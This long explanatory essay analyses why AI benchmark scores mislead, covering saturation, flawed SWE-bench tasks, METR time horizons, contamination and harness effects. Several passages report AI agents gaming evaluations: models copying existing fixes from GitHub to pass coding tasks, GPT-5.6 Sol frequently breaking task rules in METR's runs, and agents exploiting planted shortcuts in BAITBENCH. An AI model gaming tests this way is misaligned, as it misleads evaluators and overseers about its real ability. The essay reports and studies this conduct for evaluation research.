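Developers choose which scores to publish. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. The companies tended to report a benchmark less often, or not at all, once their models did well on it, and scores usually fell when a harder one took its place. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of the 52. The other 25 were mostly recent, with 15 from 2025 and eight from 2024.

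An example shows what this does to a trend. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and that scores on two tests follow the same S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5 × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope of 1.5 sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The difficulty is 0 for the old test and 5 for the new one.

| Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 82% | 0.2% |
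| 2 | 95% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 82% |

On the old test, the yearly gain shrinks from 32 points to 13, then 4, then less than 1, so progress seems to stall, as it did on MMLU after 2023. If developers switch tests when ability reaches 3, the best model starts again at 5%, and its successors score 18%, 50% and 82%, for yearly gains of 13, 32 and 32 points. Comparing the last year before the switch, when scores rose 4 points, with the second year of the new test, when they rose 32, makes progress look about eight times faster, although ability rose by one unit in both years.

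The false leap is likely in practice because designers want a new test to be hard for current models. Scores therefore start near the floor, then rise along the steepest part of the curve with the first good models that follow. Comparing the same models' results on both tests can reveal the mistake. In the example, the two tests overlap between abilities 2 and 4, where the old test's score rises from 95% to 99.8% while the new test's rises from 1% to 18%. Fitting a logistic model to overlaps like this puts many tests on one scale.

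Tests of coding agents have followed a similar pattern. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. By August 2025 the best score was about 75%. The following month, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 problems, some of which would take a professional hours or days. The same four models led on the new test "but at considerably lower scores", with the best at 23.3% (Scale AI, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025).

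Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on the Diamond set of FrontierCode, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* criticises the earlier benchmarks for checking only whether code works, whereas FrontierCode also considers its quality. A low score on a replacement test may therefore reflect a new requirement as well as harder tasks.

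Replacing one test can also change the scores in a combined index. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, although neither system had changed. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests, so dropping its worst result was enough to produce the jump.

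### One point near the top

A model that goes from 98% to 99% halves its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 55% cuts them by a tenth. On the S-shaped curve in the example, ability rises in proportion to the log-odds of success, ln(s/(1 − s)). The log-odds increase by 0.70 between 98% and 99% and by 0.20 between 50% and 55%. With a slope of 1.5, the first gain takes nearly six months of steady progress and the second takes less than two.

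This comparison depends on the assumed curve, and a gain near the top is also harder to detect. On a 500-item test, a model that scores 98% makes ten errors and one that scores 99% makes five, but two equally good models would differ by at least five errors about a quarter of the time by chance. METR's time-horizon estimates have a related weakness once models complete most of the longest tasks in the set, because a few failures then determine the result.

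The calculation also assumes that a perfect solver would score 100%, but it wouldn't on a test with errors, such as MMLU. A benchmark's noise ceiling is the highest score a correct solver could earn given wrong answer keys and faulty graders. A model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that happen to match the key or satisfy the grader. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found documented quality problems, including wrong answers and leaked questions, in 40 of its 60 benchmarks.

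### Flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove flawed tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI judged the remaining error rate relatively low. But in the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

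OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't named in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

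The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks o3 struggled with, which are the ones most likely to be faulty. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a correct solver fails all 82 and the other tasks are sound, the noise ceiling is about 84%. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any faulty task would have solved 97% of the sound ones, so the apparent stall would have come mostly from the ceiling.

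But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If a model with a score of 80.9% had passed 31 of the faulty tasks, it would have solved only 89% of the sound ones. You can't tell from the total score how many of each kind a model solved.

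OpenAI then looked for signs that models had seen the benchmark in training. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to reveal them. A separate check ruled out cases where GPT-5 had given away too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. This shows that the models had seen some tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

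### A score above the estimated ceiling

The replacement had similar faults. A day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. In one task, the tests required an incorrect solution.

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

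If models failed every broken task, the highest possible score would be 73% by the first review's count or 66% by the second's. Yet OpenAI reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* confirms that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%. To score that high, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks labeled broken in the first review, or at least 105 of the 249 labeled broken in the second.

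Some of the excess arises because OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes those with lenient tests, which raise scores instead of lowering them. These tasks make up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Leaving them out raises the estimated ceiling to about 77% or 75%, which is still below 80.3%.

A model may also pass some broken tasks. When the instructions are merely vague, it may guess what the tests require or work it out from the surrounding code. Other tasks contradict their own instructions. The Decoder describes one where the instructions asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Auditors disagree about how many tasks are impossible. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had examined the whole benchmark put the share at 15–24%, which implies a ceiling between 76% and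 85%. By that estimate, 80.3% may not be above the ceiling.

The more worrying possibility is that a model knows or finds the expected answer. The tasks come from public projects that have already fixed the problems, so a model can pass even an unfair test by copying the original fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions at its highest effort setting used a fix it had looked up. When he blocked access to the existing fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. Looking up answers had therefore exaggerated the improvement between the two models.

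These results explain only part of the rise as an artefact. Even with the fixes blocked, Opus 4.8 scored nearly 50 points above the benchmark's starting score of 23.3%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the harnesses differed. Opus 4.8 scored only 69.2% in the comparison that accompanied Fable 5, and Deng and Da reported that widely used models scored at most 45% when all ran in the same harness.

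The rise also looked unusually fast because of the test's position on the curve. Over roughly the same period, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 20 points, from 74.9% to 95.0%, while the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 57. In log-odds, the gains are 1.9 and 2.6. The gain is still larger on the newer test, but it is about 1.4 times the gain on the older one, rather than nearly three times. This comparison is rough because it ignores the noise ceilings, and exposure in training may have raised either score.

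### Repairing the test

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the ceiling by fixing the tasks, repairing 391 of the 731 and discarding 89. Many repairs only changed grading files, and some removed hints that made a task too easy, so these figures do not mean that two-thirds of the benchmark had been unsolvable. When they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text.

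One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. If the system couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test required "Sample", but models that followed the instructions answered "Sample.app". After the researchers added the missing rule, all five systems they compared solved the task. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of the 27 tasks in a group with repaired instructions, and now all the frontier systems solve 15. The models hadn't necessarily improved on those tasks, because changing the wording was enough to make them pass.

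Dan and colleagues also cut off the models' internet access and graded each solution in a fresh copy of the software environment. They had found that one leading model copied existing fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and that it solved only 237 of them with the site blocked. The lost successes were 16% of the benchmark's tasks.

Under the stricter conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one of the leading models solved each task. This is strong evidence that the new noise ceiling is close to 100%. It is weaker evidence about what models could do on the original test, because the repaired instructions contain more information and Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5. The models may also remember fixes from training, which blocking the internet can't prevent.

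The repaired benchmark is nearly saturated for the best models, and Dan and colleagues warn against reading small differences in their scores as differences in ability. But it would count as only moderately saturated on the saturation index. The first and fifth systems scored 99.4% and 95.6%, which gives an index of 0.47, far below LiveBench's 0.99.

Dan and colleagues selected 51 hard tasks to tell more systems apart. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had close overall scores, 96.9% and 94.9%, because they did about equally well on the other 591 tasks. On the hard tasks, Astra solved 46 and Gemini solved 30. Part of that gap may come from the selection, since a task qualified only if at least two of five model families had failed it, and some of those failures could have been bad luck.

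## Time horizons at the edge of their task set

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Unlike a percentage score, which flattens when models reach the top of a test, a time horizon has no upper limit. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks available, a few more successes can add many hours to its estimated horizon.

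### From human times to a fitted curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly uses expert estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the times are probably too long, because the professionals know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day.

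Each model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success, p, falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls with length. METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

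Suppose a model passes 90% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 75% at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 25% at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9, 3, 1 and 1/3, falling by a factor of three each time the task length quadruples. The curve fits these results exactly with a horizon of four hours and a β of ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79. The 80% horizon is 42 minutes.

GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed about another third, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length.

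### Why six points can equal a doubling

The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, which is about 16 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain a sixteenth of the tasks. When a model's horizon doubled, its curve of success rate against task length would shift by one doubling, so its average score would rise by about six percentage points. A model family that gained six points every year would double its horizon every year. Steady growth in the raw score therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon, whether or not a doubling of time is the right unit for ability.

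Near the top of the range, a model needs a smaller gain in score to double its time horizon. The gain is roughly six percentage points multiplied by the difference between its success rates on the shortest and longest tasks. A model that passes nearly all of the shortest tasks and almost none of the longest needs the full six points, or about 14 more tasks in a set of 230. If the same model passed 80% of the longest tasks, it would need little more than one point, or about three more tasks.

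### When the long tasks run out

An invented test with ten tasks at each of four lengths illustrates the effect. A model solves all ten 15-minute tasks, nine of the one-hour tasks and eight of the four-hour tasks. The table shows how its fitted horizons depend on the number of 16-hour tasks it solves.

| 16-hour tasks solved | Raw score | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 16 hours | 3.7 hours |
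| 6 | 82.5% | 24 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 7 | 85% | 45 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 8 | 87.5% | 137 hours | 9.2 hours |

Each extra task solved adds 2.5 points to the raw score, but the third adds 92 hours to the 50% horizon. The test has no tasks longer than 16 hours, so any horizon beyond that comes from extending the curve. The 80% horizon moves much less because it stays within the range of task lengths the test covers.

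METR (2026) tried to prevent this problem in January 2026 by expanding its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number that last at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the expanded set as "now nearly saturated".

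Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, that range covers more than two years of progress. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. Becker was referring to an estimate of about 14.5 hours, apparently from before METR corrected a modelling mistake in March.

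In a note that month on its own assumptions, METR (2026) reported that excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models, the change was only 5–10%. The difference came almost entirely from five machine-learning research tasks that METR had taken from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50%.

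Opus 4.6 might have done well on those tasks because it was trained on them, but Anthropic told METR that it was not, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The model also does well on other tasks that involve making a program faster or better. METR therefore suspects the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. A real improvement at one kind of work can look like a much broader leap if that kind of work is common among the longest tasks.

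The human times add further uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which probably makes the highest horizons too long. One rough correction lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

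### Failing easy tasks can raise the estimate

METR also changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

This happens because the fitted curve has only one slope. A steep curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. If the curve puts the chance of success at 99.9% and the model fails, the penalty is ln(1,000), or 6.9, compared with 0.7 for failing a task with an even chance of success. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few very long tasks to bring that estimate back down.

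The invented test can reproduce this. If the model that solved six of the 16-hour tasks had failed one of the ten 15-minute tasks, its 50% horizon would rise from 24 hours to 47, while its 80% horizon would fall from 4.4 hours to 2.8.

Models probably fail the shortest and longest tasks for different reasons. A model may fail a one-minute task because of an occasional slip that has little to do with the task's length, and a 20-hour task because it can't do the work. Fitting one slope to both kinds of failure lets the slips affect the estimate of how much difficult work the model can do. In METR's tests, replacing the short failures with successes substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the end of the task set.

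The mistake METR corrected in March had a similar effect. The fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

METR also compared the usual curve with several alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it from the remaining tasks. One alternative gave all models the same slope, and another assumed that a model fails at least 0.5% of attempts even on trivial tasks. The common slope gave the best predictions, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. With that slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over eight hours. Most of the reasonable changes METR tried also lowered the recent 50% horizons, so 12 hours is probably too high, although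 the lower estimates all fall within the original interval.

### Three estimates from the same runs

Scoring decisions can matter even more than the shape of the curve. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model broke task rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the horizon two other ways.

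| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Even if horizons doubled every four months, that would be about a year and a half of progress, yet all three estimates are for the same AI model.

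Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do under the rules. Counting them as failures is safer, but it may underestimate the model if it could have solved some of those tasks properly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's upper limit. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

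METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI. Even the model's rank by time horizon was unclear, since 11.3 hours is slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6 and 270 hours is far above it.

### Rankings and long trends

Time horizons are more useful for ranking models when rule-breaking is rare and each model fails many of the tasks. METR thinks the largest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the set. Because the models take largely the same tasks, an unusually easy group of long tasks tends to raise all their estimates together. One model can therefore be clearly better than another even if their confidence intervals overlap. METR calculates each interval separately, so the intervals alone don't show how certain a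 ranking is. A direct test would draw random samples of tasks and compare both models' horizons on each sample.

Long trends are also fairly robust to errors in individual estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Lee gives horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is 12.4 doublings in 78 months, or one every 6.3 months. If the GPT-5 figure were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would still be between 5.8 and 6.8 months. But the same error in the estimate for Opus 4.6 could erase its apparent gain over GPT-5.2.

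A robust trend on these tasks may still be a poor guide to other work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in the companies' own research than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. This is a serious objection to those forecasts, but not to METR's ranking of models on its own tasks.

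### Measuring the strongest models in late 2026

Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning when it published a time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder gives as at least 16 hours. Longer tasks could extend the range, but Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find someone willing to do it. A commenter replying to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that most tasks of 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained, so longer tests may also be less valid.

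METR nevertheless updated its evaluations in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks, with estimated human completion times, and more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models still have room to improve on these tasks, but grading them requires human judgement.

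METR is also trying measures that don't depend on passing or failing, such as the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

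Another approach measures how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The comparison used only one task, of the same general kind that had raised Opus 4.6's time horizon, so the speed-up may differ for other research.

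## Changes in training, tools and effort that raise scores quickly

A score can also jump on a test that has a sensible metric and is neither too easy nor too hard. The training data may have included the test questions, or developers may have trained the model specifically on questions of that kind. The testers may have run the model with better supporting software, or let it reason for longer. Any of these changes can raise a score from one release to the next without a matching rise in general ability.

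### Memorised answers and practised tasks

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Training on the test task is a broader and usually legitimate practice in which developers teach a model the kind of work a benchmark contains, such as answering multiple-choice questions, without showing it the benchmark's own questions.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of question. If it has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark, it scores 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68% on the benchmark but 60% on new questions. If practice raised its score from 60% to 68% instead, it also scores 68% on new questions of the same kind. New questions therefore reveal memorisation but not practice, which testers can detect only by asking for the same knowledge in another form or giving every model the same practice.

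In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the drop on new data. They asked AI agents to build prediction models and improve their scores on a public test. In each task, they planted a shortcut that was useless on a hidden test. In one task, the labels were coin flips, so no method could reliably beat 50% without cheating. Among runs scored by accuracy, the median gap between public and hidden scores was 25 points when judges decided the agent had cheated, and half a point otherwise. The judges saw the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

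Developers often look for contamination by comparing training and test texts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, for example, describes a 2026 check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find copied questions, but it can't measure how much a model gained from practising similar work. Deveci and Ataman say it is generally unknown whether better models or contamination caused a benchmark's saturation.

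### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to measure the effect of practice without knowing what was in the training data. They tested 56 base models, which had not yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, on MMLU and GSM8K. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

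accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above guessing, and α sets how fast they rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers chose that date because developers' technical reports began then to mention practices such as mixing instruction examples into the main training data. Moving the date by a few months made little difference.

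Next, they trained all 56 models further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. Older models gained far more, and many that had been guessing at random improved by ten points or more. This would be expected if the newer models had already had similar training.

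Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap by giving the practice to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups then received more practice, the difference disappeared again.

Changing the form of the questions helped to separate practice from memorisation. Testers normally score ARC (a set of grade-school questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) by checking which answer text the model rates as most likely to follow the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this form, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options as MMLU does. Removing the list of options from MMLU removed their advantage on that test. Memorised MMLU answers can't explain this pattern, so the newer models were probably better at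 multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

The case is weaker for GSM8K. Solving 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test, and there was no similar change of format to separate the two. The comparison also holds compute equal, so it leaves out any improvement from training newer models with more compute. Even at equal compute, the best accuracy still improved after the adjustment, by about a sixth as much as without it.

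Practice also changed the scale at which abilities seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² training operations, roughly the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not remove this sharp rise. After 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a model with 410 million parameters and 17 times less compute. Snell and colleagues had seen the same kind of shift when they trained weak models on a task. A developer who adds practice material between two generations of models can therefore create a jump that looks like an effect of size.

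Giving every model equal practice before a test requires permission to train them all, a lot of suitable data, and enough training to even out differences in their earlier practice. Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading closed models.

### How the harness changed ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so an AI agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model's score on each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 1. If the human needs ten actions, a model that needs 100 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Squaring makes any rise look steeper, because halving the number of actions quadruples the score until the model matches the human.

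The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, uses two harnesses. It describes the standard one as a minimal interface, identical for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, the provider adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

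| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives the 79% for Fable 5.2. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model and doesn't name the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, being so far above 79%.

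In that list, the record rises from 30.2% in late July to 99.95% in early September, or 70 points in under six weeks. On the standard harness, it rose by 32.5 points over the same period, so the change of harness accounts for the other 37 points, more than half of the apparent leap. The harness matters less over the whole period from March to November, since GPT-6.2 Astra is almost 100 points above the best launch score with the adapter and 70 points above it without.

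OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory affects scores so much. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

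By a rough estimate, changing the model raised these scores more than changing the harness did. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. With memory features, Astra scored 99.9% on those games, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public ones. That 62-point difference probably understates Astra's lead, because with the standard harness, Sol did worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

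The standard harness has changed over time, though. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a record of 1.5%, also announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. It gave the testing limit as $10,000, whereas the standard runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $26,000 and $50,000. The connection to each model may have differed too. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Nobody has published a run of the March models under the November conditions, so part of the rise on the standard harness may also come from changes in setup. These changes seem unlikely to explain most of the rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July, after the prompt had changed.

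### Custom harnesses and practice on puzzle games

A harness designed for the benchmark can raise scores more than general memory features do. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model. They ran Opus 4.8 first, used Fable 5 on every game where Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game, which raises the total somewhat.

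This suggests that the older models could already do much of the task when somebody else supplied the method, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A harness can contain its designers' solution to the problem, in which case a high score partly reflects their reasoning.

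By September, the model was supplying more of its own method. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for recording objects, rules and plans on the standard harness. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game. This looks like a real gain in ability, because people no longer had to provide the notation or the programs.

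Practice may explain some of the gain that remains when the harness is held fixed. ARC Prize reports top scores only on games it keeps private, a policy that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes for the earlier versions. This makes it harder to memorise the answers, but the format has been public since March, and developers can make thousands of similar games to train on.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's record on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though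 his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize credits the record to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and repeating the equal-practice experiment with puzzle games would help show how much each contributed.

The size of that record is also misleading. Opus 5's 30.2% was almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but ARC Prize says Anthropic's Fable-class models scored around 20%. The results page has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, so it shows one large step where there were probably two smaller ones.

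### One model, many scores

Most leading models now have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write to themselves before acting. Suppose a model scores 50% when it uses 10,000 tokens per question and gains five points each time that number doubles. With 80,000 tokens, it scores 65%. If a company tested last year's model with 10,000 tokens and this year's with 80,000, the new model would score 15 points higher even if the two were identical. Testing both with the same number of tokens would remove the gap.

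A real improvement raises the whole curve of score against budget, so the newer model scores higher at the same budget. A newer model may also keep improving at budgets where the older one levelled off. A single score can't distinguish either case from a gain that came only from a larger budget.

ARC Prize published twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games, with the cost of each run:

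| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
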